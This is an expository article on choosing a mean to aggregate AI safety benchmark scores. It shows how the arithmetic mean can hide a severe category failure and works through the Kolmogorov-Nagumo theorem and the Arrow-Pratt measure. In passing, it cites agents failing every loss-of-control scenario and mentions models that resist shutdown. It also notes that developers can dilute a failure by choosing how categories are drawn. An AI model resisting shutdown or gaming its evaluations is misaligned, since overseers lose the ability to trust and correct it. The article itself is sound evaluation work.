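# Choosing a mean for AI safety scores: when the arithmetic average hides a severe failure

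## How one number can hide a severe failure

A safety score measures how safely an AI model behaved in a test, with a higher score meaning safer behaviour. It is usually the share of test items the model handled safely, from 0 to 1, in which case one minus the score is the failure rate. Few readers can act on thousands of separate results, so testers combine them, usually by taking the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The arithmetic mean allows good results in one place to offset a bad result in another. Some other means allow much less offsetting, and switching from one mean to another can reverse the ranking of two models.

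### Where the scores come from

A safety test of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, usually starts with a list of prompts that ask for something harmful or try to lure the model into it. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 3,489 such prompts in English and Chinese. It sorts them into 11 hazard categories, each covering one kind of harm, such as suicide and self-harm, and splits these into 34 narrower categories and 84 labels. Each prompt has its own checklist of concrete harms and permitted exceptions. An evaluator (or judge), here a second language model, checks each answer against that list. An answer is unsafe if it triggers at least one listed harm and no exception applies. The tested model's failure rate is the share of its answers that are unsafe.

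The result depends on the evaluator as well as the model under test. On 236 human-labeled answers, the judge that Li and colleagues used agreed with the humans 95.34% of the time when given the checklist and 87.29% of the time when given a generic safety instruction instead.

Much information is lost before scores are averaged across categories. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity. In the rest, a workable weapon design and a mild insult can each count as one failure. The name of a score is also a poor guide to what it measures. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 benchmarks and found the label "safety score" used for quite different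 quantities. In one benchmark it measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, and in another it is a weighted score for medical safety.

Developers may also have to choose an aggregate during training, even for a single reward. A reward model learns from preference data to score responses, and developers use its scores to train another model. These scores need not lie between 0 and 1. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) describes two common designs. An outcome reward model gives one number for a complete solution. A process reward model scores every step, and the developer then combines the step scores, typically by taking their sum or their minimum. A strong step can make up for a bad one in a sum but not in a minimum.

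### Why people want a single number

One reason to report a single average is to make models easier to compare. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which presents a model for content safety, reports simple arithmetic averages over groups of tests and describes them as "concise summary indicators for cross-model comparison". For one test set, it gives two averages, one with the spam and flooding category and one without it. Evaluators therefore also choose which categories to include before they choose a mean.

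Decisions about release or purchase also favor a single score, because they end in a yes or a no. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, converts the percentage of a model's responses that violate its standard into one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. A model earns the top grade only if that percentage is at most 0.1%. The overall grade pools the responses from all hazard categories, so it depends on an average of the category failure rates, weighted by the number of responses in each category. *AILuminate* also grades each hazard separately, so a careful reader can see failures that the overall grade hides, but Solanke worries that users often choose by reputation, metric names and headline numbers.

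The need for one number is stricter in training, where the algorithm has to reinforce one of two responses over the other. If one response scores higher on honesty and the other on harmlessness, the separate scores don't determine which is better overall, so some rule has to rank the responses.

### Two models and ten hazard categories

Suppose a tester scores two models on ten equally weighted hazard categories. Model A scores 0.99 in nine categories and 0.10 in the tenth, cyber offence. Model B scores 0.88 in all ten. The arithmetic mean is (9 × 0.99 + 0.10)/10 = 0.901 for A and 0.88 for B. A has the higher mean, although it handles only one in ten cyber offence items safely.

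A scores 0.11 higher than B in each of nine categories, a total of 0.99, and 0.78 lower in the tenth. Offsetting a low score with high scores elsewhere is called compensation, and here nothing limits it. Even if A scored 0 in the tenth category, its mean would be 0.891, still higher than B's.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted arithmetic average of two or more scores can rank a system that scores 0 on a critical dimension above one that scores higher on it. If the critical dimension has weight w, a system that scores 0 there and 1 on every other dimension averages 1 − w. It therefore outranks any system that has the same score b on every dimension, where b is above 0 and below 1 − w. With ten equally weighted dimensions, 1 − w is 0.90, so a system that fails one dimension entirely can outrank any system with a uniform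 score below 0.90. The paper recommends using a composite score only to rank systems that have already met the safety requirement, and never to decide whether they meet it.

Real models can also do well overall while failing every test in one category. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents with access to files in a simulated office. Each scenario starts with harmless edits and leads up to a risky request, and the agent fails only if it puts a file into an unsafe state that the testers specified in advance. GLM 5.1 failed in 20.6% of scored cases and GPT-5.3 Codex in 23.1%, which put both among the four best models. Yet both failed every scenario about loss of control, a risk category from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Every model's failure rate in that category is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the category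 contains about ten of the roughly 156 scored cases per model. If so, failing all of them adds only about six percentage points to a model's overall failure rate.

The same results contain something close to a reversal. Kimi K2.6 had a higher overall failure rate than GLM 5.1, at 25.0%, yet it did better in all three categories that Bisconti and colleagues took from the code of practice:

| Failure rate | GLM 5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
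|---|---|---|
| Overall | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| Loss of control | 100% | 70% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 50% | 30% |
| Cyberattack | 62% | 25% |

A buyer who cares mostly about these hazards would reverse the overall order (and might well accept neither model).

Averages can also make different models look similar. Li and colleagues picked out three models with overall failure rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear prompts ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Reporting scores by category can still hide such gaps if the categories are broad. The three models differed by 0.3 percentage points on crime and violence, but by 8.3 points on the animal welfare subcategory within it.

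### A family of means

The arithmetic mean belongs to a large family, the quasi-arithmetic means. Each of them is an ordinary average on a transformed scale. The tester picks a function f, the generator, which must be continuous and strictly monotone (always rising or always falling). The recipe is then to apply f to every score, take the arithmetic mean of the results, and transform back with the inverse function f⁻¹:

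M(x₁, …, xₙ) = f⁻¹( [f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)] / n )

If some categories matter more than others, a weighted average can replace the plain one inside the brackets. A few plausible axioms about averaging lead to exactly this family of means.

For the geometric mean, the generator is the logarithm. Each of A's nine good scores becomes −0.010, and its bad score becomes −2.303. The average is −0.239, and applying the exponential function, the logarithm's inverse, gives 0.787. B's ten scores are equal, so B gets 0.88 under this and every other mean in the family. The ranking changes because the logarithm stretches the low end of the scale. On the log scale, A leads B by a total of 1.06 in the nine good categories but trails by 2.17 in the tenth.

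*Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) lists the commonly used members of the family. The table gives the value of each for model A, to compare with B's constant 0.88.

| Mean | Generator f(x) | Calculation | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | x² | square root of the average square | 0.940 |
| Arithmetic | x | sum of the scores divided by n | 0.901 |
| Geometric | log x | nth root of the product | 0.787 |
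| Harmonic | 1/x | n divided by the sum of the reciprocals | 0.524 |
| Power, with exponent p | xᵖ | average of the pth powers, raised to the power 1/p | 0.860 at p = 0.5 |
| Exponential, with b > 0 | exp(−x/b) | −b times the logarithm of the average of exp(−x/b) | 0.856 at b = 1; 0.330 at b = 0.1 |

Marichal reports that two generators f and g define the same mean exactly when one is a linear function of the other, that is, when g(x) = r·f(x) + s with r ≠ 0. Natural and base-ten logarithms therefore give the same geometric mean.

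The first four rows of the table are power means, with p equal to 2, 1, 0 and −1. When p = 0, x⁰ is 1 for every score and cannot serve as a generator, so by convention we use the geometric mean, which the power means approach as p approaches 0. When p is 0 or negative, the generators are defined only for scores above zero, since neither log 0 nor 1/0 exists.

As p falls without limit, the power means approach the lowest score. Reporting that score instead of an average is worst-case aggregation, and it gives A 0.10. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical monograph, explains that the minimum itself is outside this family because a quasi-arithmetic mean rises whenever any score rises, while the minimum may not. If A improved from 0.99 to 1 in all nine good categories, its minimum would stay at 0.10.

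### Where the order flips

When scores are not all equal, their power mean increases with p. A's mean therefore rises from near 0.10, when p is far below zero, to 0.901 at p = 1, while B's stays at 0.88. The two cross once, near p = 0.71, with B higher below that exponent and A higher above it. The crossing is much closer to the arithmetic mean (p = 1) than to the geometric mean (p = 0), so a fairly small departure from ordinary averaging is enough to change which one ranks higher.

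High scores can still compensate for a low one beyond the crossing. Under the geometric mean, A would tie with B if its score in the tenth category rose to about 0.305. It would need 0.44 under the harmonic mean and 0.88 under the minimum. A model can therefore have a higher geometric mean than B and still fail two thirds of the items in one category. Marichal treats compensation as a feature of means in general, because the result lies between the lowest and highest scores, so a good score can make up for a bad one. The members of the family differ in how much compensation they allow.

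*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much the choice of mean can change an overall score, using an example about general capability. Fourati took GPT-5's published scores in ten cognitive domains, each scored from 0 to 100, and calculated power means with different exponents. The overall score was 58 with the arithmetic mean, 50 with an exponent of 0.5, 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. The steep fall comes largely from a score of 0 for storing long-term memories. The geometric mean is above 0 only because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.

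### What the example leaves open

The same twenty scores can rank model A above model B or below it, depending only on which mean is used. This does not establish that B is safer. If users run into the ten hazards equally often and every failure does the same damage, A produces 99 harmful answers per thousand requests and B produces 120, so the arithmetic mean ranks them correctly. If the tenth category covers attacks that would be disastrous if even one succeeded, A's lead matters very little. But B also fails 12% of the items in that category, and a cautious developer might release neither model.

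*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes commensurability from compensability, which are easy to confuse. Scores are commensurable if a difference of, say, 0.05 means the same amount of improvement in each component. They are compensable if a gain on one component may offset a failure on another for the use at hand. Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 establishes neither property. The paper accepts that compensation may be fine for an index that is only descriptive, which suggests that the right mean can depend on the purpose even when the scores stay the same.

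*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that produce long videos, combines scores in three ways. When it checks the same requirement in several episodes, it keeps the lowest score, so 0.9 and 0.6 yield 0.6 rather than their mean of 0.75. It takes a geometric mean across dimensions of quality and an arithmetic mean of success and honesty. *VAHBench* notes the drawback of the arithmetic mean, which is that 0.8 for success and 0 for honesty average to 0.4, whereas their geometric mean would be 0. The evaluator therefore reports both scores next to their average.

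Anyone who reduces safety results to one number faces two questions. The first is which means are admissible, given what the scores measure and how an average should behave. The second is which of those means fits the decision at hand, whether that is ranking models, approving a release or training the next system.

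## The Kolmogorov-Nagumo theorem and what its axioms demand of safety scores

In 1930 Andrei Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently set out a few conditions for a function to count as an average and proved that only the quasi-arithmetic means satisfy them all. A tester who accepts those conditions for safety scores then only has to choose a generator. Using any other rule, such as reporting the lowest score, means rejecting at least one of the conditions.

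### The theorem

A test suite may gain or lose categories, and its average should still mean the same thing afterwards. The theorem allows for this by using a family of functions M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, one for each number of inputs, with all inputs taken from the same interval of numbers. Marichal (1998) states the theorem with five axioms in *On an axiomatization of the quasi-arithmetic mean values without the symmetry axiom*. In the table, m is the mean of the first k scores.

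| Axiom | Formal condition | Demand on a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Each Mₙ is continuous | A tiny change in one score never makes the overall score jump |
| Strict increase | Raising one input and holding the rest fixed raises Mₙ | Every improvement in any category shows |
| Symmetry | Reordering the inputs leaves Mₙ unchanged | It makes no difference which hazard has which score |
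| Reflexivity | Mₙ(x, …, x) = x | A model that scores 0.88 everywhere scores 0.88 overall |
| Replacement | Mₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) = Mₙ(m, …, m, xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ), with m repeated k times | The tester can summarize part of the suite first |

If a family of means satisfies all five axioms, then every Mₙ is a quasi-arithmetic mean with the same generator f. Conversely, every generator yields a family that satisfies the axioms. Since rescaling or shifting f leaves the means unchanged, and no other change to f does, a tester working on a closed interval can set f to 0 at the lowest score and 1 at the highest without altering any result. In *Mean, What do you Mean?*, de Carvalho (2016) recommends the theorem to statistics teachers for explaining to students what makes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all means.

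Whether a mean satisfies the axioms can depend on the interval of allowed scores. The geometric and harmonic means satisfy them only on scores above 0. By the usual convention, a single 0 makes either mean 0 regardless of the other scores, which violates strict increase. The exponential means, and the power means with a positive exponent, satisfy the axioms on the whole range from 0 to 1.

### How the proof builds the generator

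The proof constructs f from mixtures of very bad and very good scores. This sketch follows Kiss and Shulman's *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* (2026). Let a be the lowest possible score and b the highest.

1. Repeating every score equally often changes nothing. To see that M₄(x, x, y, y) = M₂(x, y), reorder the four scores as x, y, x, y and replace each pair by its mean. That leaves four copies of M₂(x, y), and by reflexivity their mean is M₂(x, y).

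2. For any fraction p/q between 0 and 1, let ψ(p/q) be the mean of q scores, of which p equal b and the rest equal a. Step 1 ensures that 1/2 and 2/4 give the same value. By strict increase, ψ rises with the share of good scores.

3. Take ψ(1/4), the mean of three a's and one b, and ψ(3/4), the mean of one a and three b's. By replacement, the mean of these two values equals the mean of all eight scores together. Those are four a's and four b's, so the result is ψ(1/2). In the same way, the mean of ψ(z₁), …, ψ(zₙ) is always ψ of the arithmetic mean of z₁, …, zₙ.

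4. It remains to extend ψ from fractions to all shares between 0 and 1, which works unless ψ has a jump. Suppose it jumped at some share z, from y₁ just below z to y₂ just above. The mean of y₁ and y₂ lies strictly between them. By continuity, so does the mean of two values of ψ taken close enough to z on either side. Step 3 makes this mean a value of ψ as well, at the midpoint of the two shares, which need not be z. But ψ has no values between y₁ and y₂ except possibly at z itself, so there cannot be a jump.

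The generator f is the inverse of ψ. For any score x, f(x) is the share of best scores that makes a mixture of best and worst scores worth exactly as much as scoring x every time.

Suppose half the categories in a suite score 0.10 and the other half score 1. The suite's overall score is 0.55 under the arithmetic mean, 0.316 under the geometric mean and 0.182 under the harmonic mean. All three means satisfy the axioms, so two testers who accept every axiom can still give this suite overall scores that differ by a factor of three.

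A tester can also use this construction to find which generator matches their own judgment. They ask which uniform score would be as acceptable as the half-and-half suite, then repeat the question for other mixtures. Economists do much the same with gambles when they look for a certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person values as much as the gamble. *Utility and Means in the 1930s* (Muliere and Parmigiani, 1993) relates the early theorems on means to expected utility theory, where the utility function plays the role of f.

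### A short history

The replacement axiom is older than the theorem. Marichal traces it to Bemporad, who used it in 1926 to characterize the arithmetic mean. In 1929 Oscar Chisini defined a mean as the single value that can replace every data point without changing some quantity of interest. The mean annual growth of a population, for example, is the constant rate that would produce the same total growth. Chisini's former student Bruno de Finetti objected that such a mean need not lie between the smallest and largest inputs.

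In 1931 de Finetti extended the Kolmogorov-Nagumo theorem from lists of numbers to distributions, where each value occurs with some frequency. Cifarelli and Regazzini's survey of his work explains that this requires a version of replacement in which changing part of a distribution does not change the overall mean, as long as that part keeps its own mean. This version fits test suites in which some kinds of request are much more common than others.

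Aczél, in *On mean values* (1948), dispensed with the family. For a single function M of two inputs, Aczél replaced the replacement axiom with bisymmetry:

M(M(x, y), M(u, v)) = M(M(x, u), M(y, v))

If x and y form the top row of a table and u and v the bottom row, the left side averages the rows first and the right side averages the columns first. Together with the other four axioms, bisymmetry again yields a quasi-arithmetic mean. Aczél also found that without symmetry, the result is a weighted mean, f⁻¹(p·f(x) + (1 − p)·f(y)), with p strictly between 0 and 1.

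Aczél's proof relied on continuity. More than seventy years later, *Characterization of quasi-arithmetic means without regularity condition* (Burai, Kiss and Szokol, 2021) proved that for two inputs continuity follows from the other axioms. Kiss and Shulman extended this to any number of inputs and to the original theorem about families. Their argument replaces the fourth step of the proof. If the values of ψ skipped a gap from X to Y, then averaging each end with another score t would produce a new interval, from M(X, t) to M(Y, t). They show that uncountably many choices of t give intervals that do not overlap. That is impossible, because each interval would contain a different fraction and there are only countably many fractions.

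These results require reflexivity. Without it, a bisymmetric, strictly increasing function can have jumps. Kiss (2026), in *On noncontinuous bisymmetric strictly monotone operations*, constructed examples of the form f⁻¹(α·f(x) + β·f(y)), where the positive coefficients α and β do not add up to 1.

In June 2026 it was still unknown whether continuity also follows without symmetry. That November, Kiss and Okamura (2026) proved that it does in *On regularity-free characterization of bisymmetric means*. For any fixed number of inputs, a reflexive, bisymmetric and strictly increasing function must be a weighted quasi-arithmetic mean, and its weights are unique. ChatGPT 6 Astra suggested one step of the proof. In parallel, Burai, Kiss and Szokol (2026), in *Constructive algebraic methods for bisymmetric means*, built the generator explicitly for certain weights, such as 2/3 and 1/3.

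Kiss and Okamura's theorem treats each number of inputs separately, so if a test suite grows from ten categories to eleven, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the old and new weighted means share a generator. Kiss and Okamura show that a stronger form of bisymmetry, for rectangular tables of every size, does guarantee it. It is an open question which weighted versions of the replacement axiom would also be enough.

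### Reflexivity and strict increase

Reflexivity keeps the overall score on the same scale as its parts. The sum of step rewards that some developers use in training violates it, since ten steps at 0.9 add up to 9. The product of the category scores also violates it. If failures are independent, this product is the probability that a model safely handles ten requests, one from each category. For model B, which scores 0.88 in all ten categories, the product is 0.279. With twenty such categories it would be 0.078, although the model would be no worse. Taking the nth root removes this dependence on the number of categories and gives the geometric mean, which ranks models in the same order as the product, so requiring reflexivity loses little.

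Every mean that the theorem allows lets a gain in one category offset some loss in any other, because the axioms require the mean to be continuous and strictly increasing. Suppose a model's score for refusing to write spam rises from 0.90 to 0.95. By strict increase, its overall score rises too. By continuity, a small enough fall in its cyber offence score lowers the overall score by less than that rise, so the overall score still ends up higher. The generator determines how large a fall the spam score can offset, but no generator reduces it to zero.

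Someone who thinks that no progress on spam can excuse any loss on cyber offence has to reject an axiom. Rejecting continuity alone doesn't help, because the other axioms imply it. The natural choice is to reject strict increase, which allows the minimum. The minimum satisfies all the other axioms. It is continuous, symmetric and reflexive, and it satisfies replacement because replacing every score in a group with the group's lowest score doesn't change the lowest score in the whole list.

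Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is for. GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.3 Codex both failed every loss-of-control scenario in *Boiling the Frog*, so the minimum over hazard categories would give each of them 0, however much their developers improved them on cyberattacks. That is acceptable if failing one category should block release anyway, but it is a poor way to track progress or to choose between two models that share a worst category. A tester can compare models by their lowest scores and break ties by the next lowest, but this only ranks the models, and no single number can represent that ranking on a continuous scale of scores.

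If a mean may stay the same, but not decrease, when an input rises, instead of having to increase, then the minimum, the maximum and many other functions qualify. Marichal describes this family as rather intricate, even when the means must be continuous. Without continuity, it also includes rules that resemble a safety threshold. Kiss and Okamura give an example for two inputs between −1 and 1. If both are negative, or neither is, the rule returns their ordinary average. If only one is negative, it returns half of that input and ignores the other.

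To apply this to safety, suppose that the required score is 0.90 and measure each score by its distance above or below that level. Scores of 0.90 and 1.00 both pass, and their average is 0.95. If the lower score slips to 0.899, its distance is −0.001, half of which is −0.0005, so the result drops to 0.8995. Once one score misses the requirement, a surplus in the other no longer helps. Many cautious evaluators would want this, and the rule is symmetric, reflexive and bisymmetric. But it jumps at the threshold, so on a 100-point scale, measurement noise of a tenth of a point there can move the overall score by five points. How to classify all rules of this kind is an open question.

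### Hazards of unequal gravity

Symmetry is the least plausible of the axioms for safety scores. It requires that a model scoring 0.10 on weapons advice and 0.99 on insults receive the same overall score as a model with the two scores swapped. Few people would accept that, unless the tester has already adjusted the scores for severity.

The usual remedy is to give graver hazards more weight. The theorems of Aczél and of Kiss and Okamura support this, because dropping symmetry while keeping bisymmetry adds only fixed positive weights to the mean. Even the symmetric theorem allows whole-number weights, since counting cyber offence three times is equivalent to including three categories with identical scores.

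Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even if the generator stays the same. If cyber offence, model A's one bad category, has weight w, A's arithmetic mean is 0.99 − 0.89w, which falls below B's 0.88 once w exceeds about 12.4%. With equal weights, w is 10%, so an increase of about 2.4 percentage points is enough to reverse the ranking.

Extra weight protects only the categories that the tester thought to single out. Suppose cyber offence gets 20% and the other nine categories share the rest equally. A's arithmetic mean is then 0.812. If A had failed just as badly in one of the other nine, its mean would be 0.911, well above B's. The geometric mean with equal weights gives A 0.787 wherever the failure occurs. Weights reflect how grave each hazard is, and the tester can set them before seeing any results, while the generator determines how much a low score counts because it is low. A tester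 who cares about both needs to choose the generator as well as the weights.

The original replacement axiom lets a tester replace any subgroup of scores by its mean. Marichal proved that this axiom forces the weights to be equal, even without assuming symmetry. If the mean of two scores gives the first twice the weight of the second, then in a list of three, the first score must count twice as much as the second, and the second twice as much as the third. The first therefore counts four times as much as the third, but replacing those two by their mean requires a ratio of two to one. Only equal weights avoid this contradiction. A weighted suite needs a weighted version of the axiom, in which each group's mean uses the relative weights of its members and the group keeps their combined weight.

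### Summarizing a suite in parts

Under the replacement axiom, a laboratory can publish a mean for each part of a suite, and others can combine these means later if they know how many scores each one covers. Suppose a report on model A groups cyber offence with one other category and puts the remaining eight in a second group. The arithmetic means of the groups are 0.545 and 0.99. Weighting them by the number of scores gives 0.901, as before, while ignoring the counts gives 0.768. If the geometric mean is used throughout, the weighted result is 0.787 and the unweighted result is 0.558.

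The subtotals must also use the same generator as the final average. If the report gives arithmetic means for the two groups and a reader combines them with a geometric mean, using the correct counts, A gets 0.879, almost level with B. Arithmetic averaging within the first group hides most of the failure that the geometric mean would have revealed.

This creates a difficulty for every alternative to the arithmetic mean, because a category score is usually already an average, the share of items the model handled safely. If a tester applied replacement all the way down to single items, each scored 0 or 1, the generator would take only two values. The overall score would then depend only on the share of 1s and would rise with it. Every mean that satisfies the axioms on scores from 0 to 1 would therefore rank models in the same order, by their pooled share of safe answers.

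A different generator can change the ranking only if the tester treats the category as the basic unit, taking ordinary averages within each category and another mean across categories. The result then depends on how the categories are drawn. Merging cyber offence with an equally large category in which A scores 0.99 produces a category at 0.545, and A's geometric mean rises from 0.787 to 0.879 even if the merged category gets double weight. The arithmetic mean stays at 0.901. A developer who is allowed to define the categories can therefore dilute a failure before anyone applies a failure-sensitive mean. Anyone who uses such a mean should fix the categories in advance, based on the hazards themselves.

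Replacement and strict increase also imply that categories where two models tie cannot affect which model ranks higher, although they still affect both overall scores. Replacing each model's scores in the other categories with their mean leaves its overall score unchanged. The two lists of scores then differ only in that mean, so by strict increase the model with the higher mean in those categories has the higher overall score.

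This lets a tester who wants to compare two models skip the tests on which they are known to agree. It is also a substantive claim about safety, because a shared weakness may matter to the comparison if failures interact. For example, poor refusal of cyberattack requests could be much worse in models that also resist shutdown. The order of two models might then depend on whether both resist shutdown.

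The median violates replacement, as de Finetti observed. Suppose model C scores 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90 in three categories and model D scores 0.85 in all three. C has the higher median, 0.90 against 0.85. If we add two categories in which both models score 0.80, C's median falls to 0.80 while D's remains 0.85, so tests on which the models do equally well reverse their order. Using a subtotal also changes the result. Replacing C's first three scores with their median of 0.90 removes the 0.10 and raises the median of all five from 0.80 to 0.90. The median also does not reflect many real improvements. C could raise its 0.10 to 0.70 without changing its median in either suite.

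Rounding averages to whole numbers can violate replacement. Suppose evaluators rate answers from 1 to 5 and round every average to the nearest whole number, with halves going up. Ratings of 1, 2 and 1 average 1.33, which rounds to 1. If the tester first summarizes the 1 and the 2 as 2, the list becomes 2, 2 and 1, and the result is 2. A different rounding rule wouldn't help much, since Couceiro and Grabisch (2016) report that any whole-number mean that satisfies replacement depends only on the lowest and highest inputs. Subtotals combine correctly if testers keep the decimals and convert to grades only at the end.

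### Judges and suites

Safety results often form a table, with a row for each judge and a column for each test suite. Replacement and reflexivity together imply bisymmetry, meaning that the mean of the row means equals the mean of the column means. Both equal the mean of all the entries. A tester who uses one quasi-arithmetic mean throughout can therefore combine judges first or suites first and get the same score.

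Using different rules for rows and columns removes this freedom. Take two judges who disagree completely about two suites:

| | Suite 1 | Suite 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge 2 | 0 | 1 |

Averaging over the judges gives each suite 0.5, so the lowest suite score is 0.5. Taking the lower of the two judges' scores for each suite instead gives 0 for both suites, and their average is 0, the worst possible score. The result is also 0 if the tester still averages over judges and takes the minimum over suites, but takes the minimum first.

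Either answer may be right. If the judges differ because their ratings are noisy, averaging them first gives a better estimate for each suite, and 0.5 is reasonable. If each judge has found a real failure that the other missed, both suites contain a serious problem and 0 is closer to the truth. A tester who combines rules in this way has to justify the order and report it. *VAHBench* uses a minimum, a geometric mean and an arithmetic mean at different stages, so it depends on such an order.

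Blending two means into one formula also breaks bisymmetry. For example, adding half the average to half the minimum gives extra weight to failures, and for two scores the formula is continuous, symmetric, reflexive and strictly increasing, but its result can depend on the order in which scores are combined. If judge 1 gives the two suites 1 and 0, and judge 2 gives both 0.5, combining each judge's scores first yields 0.25 and 0.5, and then 0.3125 overall. Combining each suite's scores first yields 0.625 and 0.125, and then 0.25 overall. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same formula to the same table and get results that differ by a quarter of the lower figure. If a formula instead subtracts a large penalty for variance, raising an already high score can lower the total.

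### What is left to choose

If a tester accepts the axioms, in their weighted form when hazards differ in severity, the theorem rules out the minimum, the median and the usual blends. It still allows a very large family of means, one for every continuous, strictly monotone function f, up to an affine change of f. The arithmetic mean belongs to this family, but the five axioms give no reason to prefer it to the geometric mean or an exponential mean. Preferring it requires a further argument, for instance from how category scores arise as shares of items, from the units of the scores or from the harm that failures cause.

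## How the generator decides whether a failure stays visible

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all satisfy the axioms, but for any list of positive scores that are not all equal, the arithmetic mean is the highest and the harmonic mean the lowest. They differ because their generators have different shapes. A generator that rises steeply at low scores and flattens at high ones brings the mean closer to the low scores, and this effect is stronger when the generator curves more sharply.

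### Comparing two generators

If f and g are increasing generators, the mean from f is at most the mean from g for every list of scores if and only if the function h(y) = f(g⁻¹(y)) is concave. A function is concave when its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. Páles and Pasteczka (2024), in *Equality and comparison of generalized quasiarithmetic means*, list this condition among several equivalent ones. If the mean from f is at most the mean from g for every pair of scores, the same is true for lists of any length and with any weights.

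One direction of the proof is short. Let yᵢ = g(xᵢ) be the scores on g's scale. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average, so

f(M_f) = average of h(yᵢ) ≤ h(average of yᵢ) = f(M_g).

Since f is increasing, M_f ≤ M_g. Conversely, if h is not concave, then for some pair of transformed scores, h at their midpoint is less than the average of h at the two scores. For that pair, M_f > M_g.

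With f = log x and g = x, h is the logarithm, which is concave, so the geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. For power means with positive exponents p < q, h(y) = y^(p/q), which is concave because p/q is below 1. Some generators, such as 1/x and exp(−x/b), decrease as the score rises. For a decreasing f, *Interval-type theorems concerning quasi-arithmetic means* (2017) gives the same rule with "convex" in place of "concave". Putting a minus sign in front of the generator is simpler, because it makes the generator increasing and leaves the mean unchanged.

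Another equivalent condition compares how large a share of the categories can be bad while the overall score still meets a target. Suppose that bad categories score 0.10, the rest score 0.99, and the target is 0.90. Up to 10.1% of the categories can be bad under the arithmetic mean, 4.2% under the geometric mean and 1.1% under the harmonic mean. One mean is less than or equal to another on every list exactly when it allows no larger a share of bad categories for every bad score, good score and target.

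### A measure of sensitivity at each score

For smooth generators, a tester can replace the pairwise check with a single quantity, −f″(x)/f′(x), where f′ is the generator's slope and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Economists call this the Arrow-Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion. Pratt's *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (reprinted in 2013) relates it to the premium a person would pay to avoid a gamble. Crawford's lecture notes, *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* (1991), prove that a person with the higher measure at every level of wealth never has the higher certainty equivalent. The same result holds for means when the generator is used as the utility function, so the generator with the higher measure at every score gives the lower mean.

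Specialists in means knew this result before Pratt. *On the best Hardy constant for quasi-arithmetic means and homogeneous deviation means* (2017) dates it to a 1948 paper by Mikusiński. In *Lower estimation of the difference among quasi-arithmetic means*, Pasteczka (2016) credits Łojasiewicz with discovering it independently.

Multiplying f by a nonzero constant or adding a constant to it leaves the measure unchanged, as it should, because neither changes the mean. For the power mean with exponent p, the measure at score x is (1 − p)/x.

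| Mean | Measure | At a score of 0.10 | At a score of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric | 1/x | 10 | 1.1 |
| Harmonic | 2/x | 20 | 2.2 |
| Exponential, b = 0.1 | 1/b | 10 | 10 |

For some pairs of means, which one is more sensitive to failure depends on the scores. The geometric mean and the exponential mean with b = 0.1 have equal measures at a score of 0.10. Above that score the exponential mean has the higher measure, so it gives model A only 0.330 while the geometric mean gives 0.787. Below 0.10 the geometric mean has the higher measure, so for two scores of 0.001 and 0.09 it gives 0.0095 while the exponential mean gives 0.036. A tester who asks for a "more failure-sensitive" mean therefore has to specify the range of scores that matters.

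### When the choice hardly matters

Suppose all the scores lie close to their arithmetic mean m, with variance v (the average squared distance from m). Approximating f near m by a parabola and averaging over the scores removes the linear term, because the distances from m add up to zero. What remains is

f(M) ≈ f(m) + v·f″(m)/2.

Near m, f(M) is also about f(m) + f′(m)·(M − m). Equating the two gives

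M ≈ m + v·f″(m)/(2f′(m)).

The generator's mean therefore falls below the arithmetic mean by about half the variance of the scores times the generator's Arrow-Pratt measure. The economics textbook chapter *13.4 Risk Aversion* derives the same formula for the risk premium on a small gamble. For a power mean with exponent p, the drop is about (1 − p)·v/(2m), where v is the variance and m is the arithmetic mean.

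If ten categories score 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99, their arithmetic mean is 0.945 and their variance is 0.000825. By the formula, the geometric mean is lower by 0.0004 and the harmonic mean by 0.0009. Sampling noise is larger than these differences unless the suite is very large. The exponential mean with b = 0.1 is lower by about 0.004, which could still decide a close comparison.

*On a Result of Cartwright and Field* (Gao, 2017) gives exact bounds on the gap between two power means. When r is between 1 and 2, s is between −1 and 1, and s is less than r, the mean with exponent r exceeds the mean with exponent s by at least (r − s)·v/(2 × highest score) and at most (r − s)·v/(2 × lowest score). In the example, the gap between the arithmetic and harmonic means is therefore between 0.00083 and 0.00092.

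Testers can use these limits to rule out some ranking reversals before they debate which exponent to use. Suppose one model leads another on the arithmetic mean. Reducing the exponent from 1 to p, where p is at least −1, lowers the leader's mean by at most (1 − p)·v/(2 × its lowest score) and cannot raise the other model's. If the lead is larger than that amount, the order stays the same for every exponent from p to 1. With the ten close scores above, a lead of 0.001 is enough to preserve the order down to the harmonic mean. Model A leads B by only 0.021 and could lose up to 0.356 under the geometric mean, so the check cannot rule out a reversal, and the order does reverse.

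The approximation is also inaccurate for model A. It gives a geometric mean of 0.861 and a harmonic mean of 0.822, while the true values are 0.787 and 0.524. The formula uses the Arrow-Pratt measure at the average score of about 0.90, but for power means the measure is nine times as high at a score of 0.10.

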